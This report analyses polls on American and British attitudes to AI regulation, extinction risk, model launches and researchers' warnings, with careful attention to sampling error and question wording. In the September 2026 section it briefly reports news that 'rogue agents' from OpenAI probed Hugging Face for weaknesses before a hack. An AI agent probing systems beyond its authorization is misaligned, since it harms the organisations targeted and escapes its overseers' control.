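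Unusually, 1,241 of Annenberg's respondents answered in both waves, so its data can also show whether individuals changed their minds. Comparing the two full samples gives a rise of 2.5 points (95% range −2.1 to +7.2). Comparing each person's two answers gives a rise of 3.4 points (−0.3 to +7.1). The second range is narrower because the same people are in both waves, which cancels out much of the random variation in who was sampled. Both ranges include zero, so Annenberg found no detectable change in four months. The survey did detect a larger change over the same period, when opposition to new data centers in the respondent's area rose from 49% to 61%.

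The gap between Annenberg's 68% and The Center Square's 45%, in the same month, is much larger than any of these movements. Leaving out people with no opinion changes the shares to 69% and 56%, which closes about two-fifths of the gap. The rest must come from the samples, the wording or the pollsters' methods. A Center Square poll of April 2025 found that 64% of registered voters wanted the government to regulate AI, but that figure isn't comparable with the 45% of June 2026, which is the share who thought the government regulated AI too little. A Vanderbilt University poll also found lower support than YouGov's, with 56% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans in favor of regulating AI, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026).

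Pew Research Center has asked whether people worry more that the government will go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. In 2023, 67% were concerned that regulation of generative AI would not go far enough (Governing, 2023). In 2024, when the question was about AI in general, about six in ten gave that answer, according to *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (Public Citizen, 2026), a list of polls compiled by an advocacy group. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 56% of AI experts were also more concerned about too little regulation than too much. The drop from 67% to about 60% is the only apparent fall in support among these polls, and it is poor evidence that opinion changed, since the question changed from generative AI to AI in general.

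People who answer "too little", "not enough" or "more" are comparing the regulation they want with the regulation they believe exists. If Congress passed strict rules, the share answering "too little" should fall even if nobody changed their mind about the right amount. The share could also rise because people think the government has become more lenient. The small increases of 2025 and 2026 may therefore partly reflect what the government did or failed to do in those years.

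People who use AI a lot are only slightly less likely to want more from the government. In Annenberg's second wave, 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little, compared with 71% of people who had not used AI in the past month. Support also extends beyond pessimists. In the first wave, 65% said "too little" and 42% expected AI's effect on the country to be negative, so at least 23% of adults wanted more regulation without expecting a negative effect. Among the small group who expected a very positive effect, 43% said the government had done too little.

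### Questions that state a cost

Nearly everyone will support a sensible-sounding rule when it has no apparent drawbacks. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 97% of adults agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. After Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026, eight in ten thought the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), a summary of an AP-NORC Center poll. Questions like these can't distinguish firm supporters from people who would change their minds if they saw a drawback.

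Suppose a person values a rule at *b* and puts its drawback at *c*. Then

support in a bare question = the share with *b* > 0

support at a stated cost = the share with *b* > *c*.

Some people see a benefit in regulation, but one smaller than its cost. They support regulation when a survey question leaves out the cost and oppose it when the question includes it. Lawmakers need to know how many such people there are, because real rules have costs and opponents will point them out.

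In the Gallup survey, Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 80% of respondents wanted the government to "maintain" its safety and data-security rules for AI even if that meant slower development. Another 9% preferred the fastest possible development even if that meant reducing the rules, and 11% were unsure. Support was 97% on the question that mentioned no trade-off, though the two questions also differ in other ways. AIPI's question, which offers a choice between mandatory standards and no regulation, includes no drawback for either option.

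The 80% is still a weaker test than it looks, because many people don't regard slower development as a cost. In a Fox News poll of January 2026, 59% of voters thought AI was moving too quickly, 33% thought the pace was right and 6% thought it too slow. For the 59%, the cost of slower development, *c*, is zero or negative, so choosing the rules also gets them something else they want. If those shares also held among Gallup's adults, a rough estimate is that at least half of the 41% who did not think AI was too fast still chose the rules. Even if all 59% were among the 80%, the other 21% must have come from that group.

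Losing ground to other countries would be a harder trade-off. In the same Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI technology than other countries, so at least 59% of adults must have both wanted an American lead and preferred to keep the rules. But the question about rules didn't mention that slower development might mean losing that lead, and some would probably have answered differently if it had. The word "maintain" also favors the status quo. A person who wants existing rules to stay may not want new ones, so Gallup's 80% isn't comparable with YouGov's share wanting more regulation.

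In a May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, 80% put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation, and 19% chose innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Because the question made people rank two good things, it is more informative than asking about either separately, but it doesn't measure how much innovation they would give up. In the same poll, 77% called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, but that question included no competing aim.

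A 2025 University of Maryland survey presented its 1,202 respondents with arguments against regulation. Steven Kull, who directs the program that ran the survey, concluded that the public is wary of government regulation but "more wary of the unconstrained development and use of AI" (Program for Public Consultation, 2025).

### Doubts about the government's capacity

Many people who want more regulation don't expect the government to do it well. In March 2024, YouGov found that 26% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, while 65% had little or none. In a May 2026 CBS News poll, 67% of adults said government policy would probably or certainly not ensure that AI is used appropriately, and 32% said it would. If the CBS figure also applied to YouGov's spring 2026 sample, at least 42% of Americans both wanted more regulation and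 doubted that policy would ensure appropriate use.

CBS asked what will happen, while YouGov asked about the government's ability to regulate AI. Someone who believes that the government could regulate AI but won't would count as doubtful in the CBS poll and confident in YouGov's. CBS also offered no "not sure" answer. CBS News noted that people who doubted government policy were especially likely to expect AI to eliminate jobs, so their doubt may partly reflect general pessimism about AI.

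Doubt that the federal government can regulate AI well has grown in Pew's polling, but the change in Fox News's polling may be sampling error. Fox News found that 39% of voters were confident in 2023 that the government could properly regulate AI, and 36% were in January 2026. Draeger (2026), in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, describes this as increasing disbelief, but the 3-point drop is within sampling error if both polls had the same 3-point margin as Fox's May 2026 poll. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% in 2024 to 67% in February 2026. The latest Pew survey had 5,119 respondents, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), and the 5-point rise is about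 twice the change needed for statistical significance with samples of Pew's size. The whole increase came from Democrats, while Republicans became less doubtful, which suggests that some respondents were judging whoever was president at the time.

In both years, Pew found that 59% of respondents had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In 2026, more people doubted the government as a regulator than doubted the companies it would regulate, yet large majorities still wanted more regulation.

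People may want somebody other than the usual officials to regulate AI, which would reconcile these answers. In the Gallup survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release, 48% wanted the government to do so, and 37% wanted each company to. Gallup also found that 54% thought the government should write the rules and 53% thought companies should write them jointly. When Navigator asked people to choose the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts outside government and the industry, 33% a new federal agency, 21% AI companies and 21% an international organisation. A federal agency gets more support when people aren't choosing between it and other bodies. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, though the word "bipartisan"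 may have raised support.

Doubt about officials' competence can raise or lower the regulation figures. Some doubters may see no point in more rules, which would lower support. Others may say the government is doing too little because they think it is failing. None of these polls asked people why they doubt officials, so the net effect is unknown.

### Federal blocking of state laws

Since 2025, some members of Congress have tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. Polls have found that more people oppose these efforts than support them, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the question asked.

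| Interviews or report | Sponsor | What the question covered | Oppose | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Common Sense Media | a moratorium on state AI regulation | nearly 60% | – |
| November 2025 | Institute for Family Studies | adding the block to the annual defense bill | 57% | 19% |
| Spring 2026 | none (YouGov's own survey) | the federal government blocking states' AI laws | 40% | 31% |

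The first two results are from Public Citizen's list. Common Sense Media campaigns for children's safety online, and the Institute for Family Studies is a think tank on marriage and family life. Their polls asked about a particular bill or a moratorium. YouGov's question included no arguments and mentioned no legislative procedure, and 30% of its respondents were not sure. Among those with an opinion, 56% opposed blocking the states from regulating AI, compared with 75% in the November poll. Some opponents in the November poll may have objected mainly to using a military spending bill to settle the matter. YouGov's result supports a much weaker claim than Public Citizen's heading, "Americans Reject Federal Preemption of State AI Regulation".

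The figure is higher still when the question mentions children. In the May 2025 poll, 81% of likely voters agreed that Congress should not ban states from passing or enforcing their own laws to protect children's safety and privacy online, about 20 points more than opposed the moratorium itself.

These results seem to conflict with the first wave of Annenberg's survey, in which 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead in regulating AI, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% were not sure. In the May 2025 poll, 53% trusted state and local leaders more than politicians in Congress to regulate AI appropriately. "Politicians in Congress" is a less appealing phrase than "the federal government", which probably explains some of the difference. The two opinions are also compatible, since states can regulate AI even if the federal government leads. When Fox News asked voters about each group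 separately in May 2026, 54% assigned a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI to the technology industry, 51% to the federal government, and 39% to state governments.

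## Whether opinion moved after particular releases

Pew's measure of general concern jumped once, between December 2022 and August 2023, and has stayed level since. Support for more regulation in YouGov's polls also rose once, between February 2023 and September 2024, and then levelled off. The simplest explanation is that ChatGPT alarmed people and the models released after it did not. Testing this requires polls that asked the same question shortly before and after each launch.

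### Launches and survey waves

The table lists the main launches since 2022, with the nearest survey waves before and after each one for either YouGov's extinction question or Pew's concerned-or-excited question.

| Launch | Date | Nearest waves of one question | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 30 November 2022 | Pew, November 2021 and December 2022 | 13 months |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 14 March 2023 | Pew, December 2022 and August 2023 | 7 months |
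| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | YouGov, March and December 2024 | 8 months |
| o1, preview version (OpenAI) | 12 September 2024 | YouGov, March and December 2024 | 8 months |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | 20 January 2025 | YouGov, December 2024 and March 2025 | 3 months |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | YouGov, June 2025 and spring 2026 | 9 months |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | 18 November 2025 | YouGov, June 2025 and spring 2026 | 9 months |
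| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | YouGov, June 2025 and spring 2026 | 9 months |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June 2026 | Pew, June 2025 and June 2026 | 12 months |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September 2026 | YouGov, spring and September 2026 | 5 months |

GPT-4o could handle speech and images as well as text, and o1 was OpenAI's first model to work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, worked similarly and was free to download.

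The two most recent launches, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, are the most likely to change minds, but they also have the least polling after them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic had judged a model of Fable 5's class too disruptive for general use less than three months before it released a public version. When Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could eventually be seen as the arrival of artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do most of the intellectual work a person can, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

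A model's launch date can also be the wrong date for separating earlier opinion from later opinion. AIPI interviewed voters from 19 to 21 January 2025, before and after DeepSeek released R1. But few Americans had heard of DeepSeek until the following week, when its app topped Apple's download chart and technology shares fell sharply. Nearly all of AIPI's responses therefore effectively predate R1, even those collected after its release.

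### Whether people still notice launches

Later releases may have had less effect because fewer people noticed them. TIME observed that many news sites ignored o3, but one launch can't show a decline. Falling attention to launches is only an assumption until it is tested with counts of news stories or online searches in the weeks after each one. Surveys do show that exposure to AI as a subject has grown.

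Pew Research Center asks how much people have heard or read about AI. The share answering "a lot" was 26% in 2022, 33% in 2023, 40% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. It was 48% in February 2026, after Pew dropped a short preamble from the question. The question has no time limit, so someone who heard a lot in 2023 can truthfully give the same answer every year, and the figure would hardly fall even if news coverage dropped. The question also covers everything from chatbots to job cuts, so a rise doesn't mean anyone noticed a new model.

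The share of adults who had heard a lot about chatbots rose from 28% in August 2024 to 44% in February 2026, when about half still didn't use one. Non-users don't experience a better model directly, and they can learn of its launch only from the news or from other people.

Exposure and concern rose together only once. The share who had heard a lot about AI rose by seven points in each of the three intervals between Pew's 2022 and 2025 surveys, while general concern rose by 14 points in the first interval and fell by a point in each of the others. Even in the first interval, growing exposure can't explain the whole jump. Suppose that the chance of being concerned depended only on how much a person had heard, and call the concerned shares *a* among people who had heard a lot, *b* among those who had heard a little and *c* among those who had heard nothing. The three groups changed by +7, −3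 and −5 points, so concern would have changed by

7*a* − 3*b* − 5*c*,

which cannot exceed 7 points, because *a* is at most 1 and *b* and *c* are at least 0. The other half of the jump, or more, must have come from people becoming more concerned than others had been after hearing equally much.

### Before and after ChatGPT and GPT-4

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey has a baseline from a year before ChatGPT's release. The Sentience Institute, the non-profit that runs it, questioned 1,232 American adults in November and December 2021 and another 1,169 between April and June 2023. Each sample had a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Many of the questions concern sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel.

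*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) compared 93 measures across the two waves and found nine significant changes. These remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, without which four or five of the 93 would be expected to appear significant by chance. They include increases in how threatened people felt by AI and in how often they came across stories about it. This is a small response given the publicity around ChatGPT's launch, but many of the questions are about how people should treat sentient machines, and ChatGPT gave people little reason to change their minds about that.

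The AIMS questions closest to extinction and regulation have no baseline from before ChatGPT. The institute asked them in a supplement in June and July 2023, when 63% supported banning AI that is smarter than humans. In the same survey, 52% were concerned about AI causing the end of the human race, close to the 53% YouGov found in April among people with an opinion. The supplement also asked about the pace of AI development, which 49% thought was too fast and 30% were content with. In February 2026, Pew Research Center found that about two-thirds thought AI was advancing too quickly and about a fifth thought the pace was right. The wording and the panels differ, so the comparison is only weak evidence of a rise in the share who think AI is moving too fast.

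Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, report that support for a ban on developing sentient AI was 58% in 2021, 62% in 2023 and 66% in late 2024. Each four-point rise is about as large as its margin of error, but the total rise is about twice its margin. The Sentience Institute's 2023 report lists the first rise among changes that were not significant, while a later summary from the institute calls it significant. The first rise came over about a year and a half that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the second over a similar period that included GPT-4o and o1. A one-time shift caused by ChatGPT would have made the first rise larger than the second. But people can oppose sentient AI for the sake of the AI itself, so this question is a poor measure of fear of extinction. The institute ran another wave of the survey in 2025, but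 Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, gives no results from it.

Local politicians' views changed much more sharply. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys in which the polling organisation CivicPulse asked random samples of elected county, town and city officials the same questions. It surveyed 524 officials in the spring of 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, about three times the change that sampling error would explain. Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

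Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other influences during that year. The second wave came after GPT-4 and the open letter, and it overlapped with another public statement by researchers about extinction. They still thought it reasonable to expect substantial jumps in support for regulation as AI advances. That has not happened so far among the general public. Support for more regulation in YouGov's polls has been roughly level since September 2024, despite the launches since then.

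The officials' answers also give a rough clue to when the 2023 shift happened. Their support was 56% before ChatGPT launched, and YouGov found 58% support among the public in February 2023, more than two months after the launch. If officials and the public held similar views in 2022, opinion changed little in ChatGPT's first ten weeks, and most of the rise came later. This comparison is only suggestive because the questions and populations differ, but it is consistent with Pew's series, in which general concern twelve days after the launch was one point above its 2021 level.

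### The launches of 2025 and 2026

Extinction concern in YouGov's long surveys rose by 8 points between March 2025 and spring 2026. Six of those points had appeared by the end of June 2025, more than five weeks before GPT-5 came out, so GPT-5 and its successors can't explain most of the rise. Concern rose by another 2 points, well within sampling error, between then and the spring 2026 wave, while OpenAI launched GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and Google launched Gemini 3.

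The launches between March and June 2025 were less prominent. YouGov began a survey a week after OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, and found that views of AI's effect on society had hardly worsened. By the end of June they were clearly more negative. Between the two surveys, Google released Veo 3, which makes realistic video, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic's chief executive also warned of heavy losses of office jobs, and the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have blocked state AI laws.

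Some of the June results suggest that unreliable answers and convincing fakes explain the change better than more capable models do. YouGov found that distrust of AI's ability to give accurate information had risen from 43% to 50% since March. The share very concerned about misleading video and audio had risen from 58% to 63%, though that rise is within sampling error. Meanwhile, only 31% of workers thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their industry, down from 48% in August 2024. If more capable models had caused the alarm, fear for jobs would probably have risen too.

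Few polls have followed the 2026 launches. Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Fable 5, in April, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. YouGov's spring wave ended on 2 April, too early to capture much reaction. The Annenberg Center polled in February–March and June–July, before and after the Mythos announcement and probably the Fable 5 launch, and found no detectable change in the share who thought the government had done too little about AI.

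Pew began its June 2026 interviews 13 days after Fable 5's launch and found general concern almost unchanged from a year earlier. The launch may still have had an effect, because Pew had found equally little change 12 days after ChatGPT's launch, and in its next wave general concern was 14 points higher. If a new model alarms people gradually, through use and news coverage, a survey two weeks after the launch will miss most of the effect. In polls taken after Astra's launch, the model's effect is hard to separate from that of Jacob Coxon's public warning, which he gave when he resigned from Anthropic five days after the launch.

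### Why the comparisons cannot isolate a release

The closest two waves in the table are three months apart, and most pairs are at least seven months apart. More frequent polls would be of limited help, because companies release models in response to each other. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI launches GPT‑5.2 AI model after ‘code red’ to counter Google competition* reports that OpenAI's chief executive declared an internal "code red" in early December 2025 because of Gemini 3, and GPT-5.2 followed within days. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 all came out within 30 days, so a monthly poll would have struggled to separate their effects.

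It isn't always clear what should count as the effect of a release. The open letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which had come out the week before. If the letter alarmed people, GPT-4 was arguably part of the cause, even for those who had never heard of the model. An estimate of a release's total effect on opinion should therefore include the effect of the warnings it provokes. But habituation is a claim about how people react to the models themselves, so testing it would require separating that reaction from the reaction to the warnings.

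### One shift, or no test

Opinion shifted between late 2022 and the summer of 2023. Pew's series and the survey of officials show this clearly, and AIMS shows it in a few measures. ChatGPT may well have started the shift, but the polls can't separate its effect from those of GPT-4 and the open letter. The little evidence on timing points more to the spring of 2023 than to ChatGPT's first weeks.

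The polls show that later launches have not together produced a lasting rise in general concern. Concern did not rise between Pew's surveys of August 2023 and June 2026, a period that includes seven launches in the table. If each had permanently added even half a point, concern would have risen by 3.5 points, more than the margin of error of about 2.5. Something else could have offset such a rise, but it would have had to lower concern by nearly the same amount.

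No poll has tested whether any particular launch moved opinion. Surveys six or twelve months apart would miss a rise that faded within a month or that other news reversed. The effects of individual launches after ChatGPT are therefore better described as untested than as absent. ChatGPT's effect has not had a clean test either, but opinion shifted enough around its release to show up in polls that were badly timed to measure it.

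### A survey that could isolate a launch

A proper test would interview a fresh sample every day with the same question in the same position, starting before the launch. Because companies often give little notice of a launch, the survey would need to run continuously. The number of interviews depends on the size of effect sought. For an 80% chance of detecting a change of *d* in a share near one half, when weighting is about as uneven as YouGov's, the number needed on each side of the launch is roughly

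*n* = 2 × 0.25 × 1.65 × (2.8 / *d*)².

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detection. Detecting a 14-point jump like Pew's would take about 330 interviews before the launch and 330 after. Detecting a 2-point effect would take about 16,200 on each side, or roughly 1,160 a day for two weeks before and two weeks after. A large opt-in panel could collect that many, since YouGov received 20,810 answers to its extinction question in a single day in April 2023.

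The survey would also need a comparison question, such as whether medicines should be more regulated, to account for general changes in mood. A single launch could still coincide with unrelated news, so the analysis should average over many launches and check that dates without launches show no similar jumps. Respondents would have to come from the same source throughout. When Pauketat and colleagues ran AIMS on two sources at once in late 2024, 66% of the main sample supported a ban on sentient AI, compared with 57% on Prolific, a platform researchers often use for quick studies. That nine-point gap was larger than the rise in the main series over three years.

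Some existing surveys could provide a rough version of this test. Rethink Priorities interviewed about 5,600 adults for its Pulse survey between February and April 2025. The previous wave ran from July to September 2024, which included the release of o1-preview. If the interviews were spread evenly over those months, their dates could show who answered before a launch and who answered after.

Pew's latest wave also overlapped with a model launch. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) is dated 26 June, the fifth of Pew's seven days of interviewing. If a fifth of the 3,488 respondents answered on or after that day, the early and late groups would have to differ by about 4.5 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Sol was also unlikely to alarm the public, because OpenAI at first offered only a limited preview. People who answer a survey in its last days may differ from those who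 answer at once for reasons unrelated to AI.

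## Polls after the researchers' warnings of 2023 and 2026

Twice since 2023, people who work on AI have made headlines by warning that it could wipe out humanity. In the spring of 2023 they did so with an open letter and a one-sentence statement. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic in protest, and the company's chief executive then called for a slowdown. Because these warnings were about extinction itself, polls taken around them should show more about what changes opinion on it than polls taken around model launches. But as with the launches, few pollsters had asked a suitable question shortly beforehand. Most of the striking figures published afterwards came from new questions, which can show how many people held a view but not whether that number had risen.

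### The letter and the statement of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause is dated 22 March 2023. On 30 May, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. The statement was easier to agree with than the letter because it didn't ask anyone to stop what they were doing.

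YouGov ran both of its April 2023 extinction polls after the letter was published, so they can't measure its effect. YouGov noted that another firm, Conjointly, had asked the same question and got similar results.

Rethink Priorities (2023) came closer to a before-and-after test of the statement. The research group polled 2,444 American adults on 14 April and another 2,407 on 2 and 3 June, three days after the statement came out. It recruited the June sample on Prolific and adjusted the answers to match the population by age, education, party, state and other traits. Both polls asked how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. The share who worried at most "only a little bit" was 71% in April and 68% in June. The share who did not worry at all fell from 27% to 24%, while the share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 21% to 24%.

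With samples of this size, chance alone could produce differences of about 2.5 points, and more after accounting for the adjustment, so a 3-point change is borderline at best. Rethink Priorities also calculated that a randomly chosen person from June would be more worried than one from the other month 52% of the time, counting ties as half. If the public were equally worried in both months, the figure would be 50%.

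The statement therefore had little effect on everyday worry in its first days. Its effect may have grown later, since Pew recorded a 14-point rise in general concern between December 2022 and August 2023. People can also accept a warning about this century without worrying about it from day to day. In the June poll, 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. When Rethink Priorities asked about support instead of agreement, 58% supported it and 22% opposed it. AIPI reported 70% agreement with a similar sentence that July, close to the 69% of Rethink Priorities' respondents who agreed when the 12% who gave a neutral answer are excluded.

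The June poll also shows that changing a question can make fear appear to surge. In April, an estimated 66% of adults called extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June, only 13% put the chance at zero, half put it at about 15% or more, and the average answer was 26%, although the most common answer was about 1%. Opinion can't have changed that much in seven weeks. Rethink Priorities had replaced a scale of phrases with percentages and asked about the risk by 2100 instead of over the next 10 and 50 years.

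### YouGov's British tracker

Since 2016, YouGov has asked Britons to choose up to three most likely causes of human extinction from a list. YouGov (2023) reports that 5% chose "robots/artificial intelligence" in 2016, 7% in February 2022, and 17% in the wave that followed the Center for AI Safety's statement. Even if YouGov interviewed only 1,000 people each time, and weighted them about as heavily as it does in the United States, the margin of error for the change would be 3.6 points, so the 10-point rise is too large to be explained by sampling error.

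The cause of the increase is less clear. The previous poll was taken nine months before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT, GPT-4, the letter and the statement all came out between the two polls. YouGov mentioned both the technology's progress and the warnings. AI was the only threat on the list that more people chose than in 2022, so a general rise in pessimism does not explain the increase.

The share of Britons who thought human extinction likely in their own lifetime was also unchanged from the year before, at between 9% and 11%. The tracker asks which threats are most likely to cause extinction, so people who think it very unlikely can still move AI up the list. AI remained far behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%).

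Support for precautions rose faster than belief in the threat. In 2023, 64% wanted the government to make realistic contingency plans for dangers from robots and AI, up from about 27% in 2016 and 44% in 2022. Almost half of the rise came before ChatGPT, in years when the share naming AI as a top threat grew by only 2 points, so some of the later rise may continue that older trend. The 64% was also only slightly higher than the 62% who wanted plans for meteorites.

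Another YouGov question gives a rough idea of whether the alarm in Britain lasted. Earlier in 2023, 17% of Britons said their first thoughts about AI concerned its apocalyptic potential, while 52% thought first of everyday matters such as jobs. The question was asked again in November, during the week of the British government's international summit on AI safety. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports that 18% then thought first of human survival, practically the same share. In the United States, extinction concern had slipped a little by that month. The summit may have kept the subject on Britons' minds, but it did not noticeably raise the share.

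### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". He said that the people building the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). That month Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, although he judged current models to be low-risk. The Center for AI Safety reported both events in its September newsletter. Within days of the resignation, Amodei published a long essay calling on the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing development. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the essay.

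The 2023 request to stop came from an advocacy group outside the laboratories, but in 2026 the heads of the laboratories asked for a slowdown. In a September 2026 Politico poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders who gave such warnings believed them, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

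The launch of GPT-6 Astra was also in the news that month. On the day Politico released its poll, The Express Tribune carried a report that "rogue agents" from OpenAI had probed the AI company Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before a major hack. Quinnipiac University introduced its own September poll as following warnings about rogue AI agents. The effect of the warnings on the September polls therefore can't be separated from the effects of the new model or the security incident.

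### What the September polls asked

The London firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. Of these, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity: 26% chose "moderate" and 37% chose a stronger answer. News reports, including Landymore's and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), described this as fear, but Public First asked how big the risk was, not how people felt about it. The published margin of error of 2.2 points doesn't account for weighting. With weights as uneven as YouGov's, it would be about 2.8.

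Other pollsters were in the field within two weeks.

| Pollster | Interviews | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | released 9 September | a bill to pause advanced AI and prohibit superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September | the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate, 22% very small or none |
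| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September | pause because AI is "good enough", or continue for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| YouGov for The Economist | 18–21 September | how serious the risks of AI are | about 42% very serious |
| Quinnipiac | released 30 September | concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all |
| Quinnipiac | released 30 September | what American AI companies should do | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |

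The 42% is an estimate that combines YouGov's party figures with the party shares it uses for weighting. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but want to slow development rather than stop it.

The polls' different answer options explain the fall in support for a pause, from 68% to 48% to 30% in date order, much better than a collapse in support during the weeks when the warnings were loudest. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters for a yes or no to a bill, as Common Dreams reported. Public First asked people to choose between pausing and carrying on. Quinnipiac offered four choices, and many people who would accept a pause probably chose the most popular one, slowing down. The 77% who wanted either to stop or to slow down are the closest match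 to the people who backed the bill.

Data for Progress released its result the day after Coxon resigned, so it must have done nearly all of its interviews before then. A year earlier, in the survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of adults had supported an immediate pause. Large majorities were thus already willing to endorse a pause before the warnings of 2026, at least when pollsters asked about it by itself.

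### New questions and old ones

Two of the highest figures from September, the 63% and the 73%, come from questions that no known earlier poll had asked, and older polls give reasons to doubt that these figures show a public newly frightened by the warnings. In July 2023, 76% of the voters in AIPI's first poll believed that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. That is a weaker claim than saying the risk is moderate, but the 76% is hard to explain if the 63% marks a surge in fear.

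Quinnipiac's own polling is a similar reason for caution about the 73%. In March 2026, 80% of its respondents were very or somewhat concerned about AI, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026). Americans were already inclined to tell Quinnipiac they were concerned, so the survival question might have produced the same 73% in March. The 73% could also be 10 points higher than the question would have produced then, and no poll shows which.

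The pattern is similar for regulation. In the September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if they slowed development, and 9% opposed them. In 2025, Gallup had found that 80% wanted to keep safety rules even if development slowed, while 9% did not. Excluding people with no opinion, support was 91% in 2026 and 90% in 2025. The questions differ, but the results do not suggest a large shift in opinion between the two polls.

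Even with rogue agents in the news, 52% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so.

YouGov's September results point more towards real change. The title of its article on the Economist poll describes concerns as "rising quickly". In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* drew the same conclusion in the week of the warnings. However, a rise measured from an earlier date may have begun well before September. The American rise in extinction concern did, without any comparable warning. On 10 September YouGov also asked Britons whether AI "ending all human life" was a realistic or unrealistic prospect. The answers can't extend the tracker that began in 2016, because the new question covers only AI, while the tracker covers a list of threats.

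### Quinnipiac's question on harm and good

After the warnings, Quinnipiac University repeated one general question in its earlier form, asking whether AI will do more good than harm, or more harm than good, in people's day-to-day lives. The earlier figures come from the university's trend tables.

| Released | More harm | More good | No opinion | More harm, leaving out "no opinion" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
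| 16 April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% | 54% |
| 30 March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% | 62% |
| 30 September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% | 61% |

The first change was 11 points, more than twice its margin of error of about 4.7. Seven of those points match a fall in the share of people with no opinion, but the pessimists' share also rose by 8 points among people who took a side, a rise that is unlikely to occur by chance.

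After the warnings, the share of people who expected AI to harm their daily lives was 2 points lower than in March. Given the margin of error, the true change could be from a fall of nearly 7 points to a rise of nearly 3. The warnings and everything else between the two polls, taken together, therefore can't have raised the share much.

Like Gallup's harm question, though, this one is a poor test of concern about extinction. The steady figure shows that the warnings did not worsen people's general view of AI, but not whether they changed minds about the danger Coxon and Hubinger had described. Rethink Priorities' question about daily worry had the same limitation in 2023, and its results also hardly changed.

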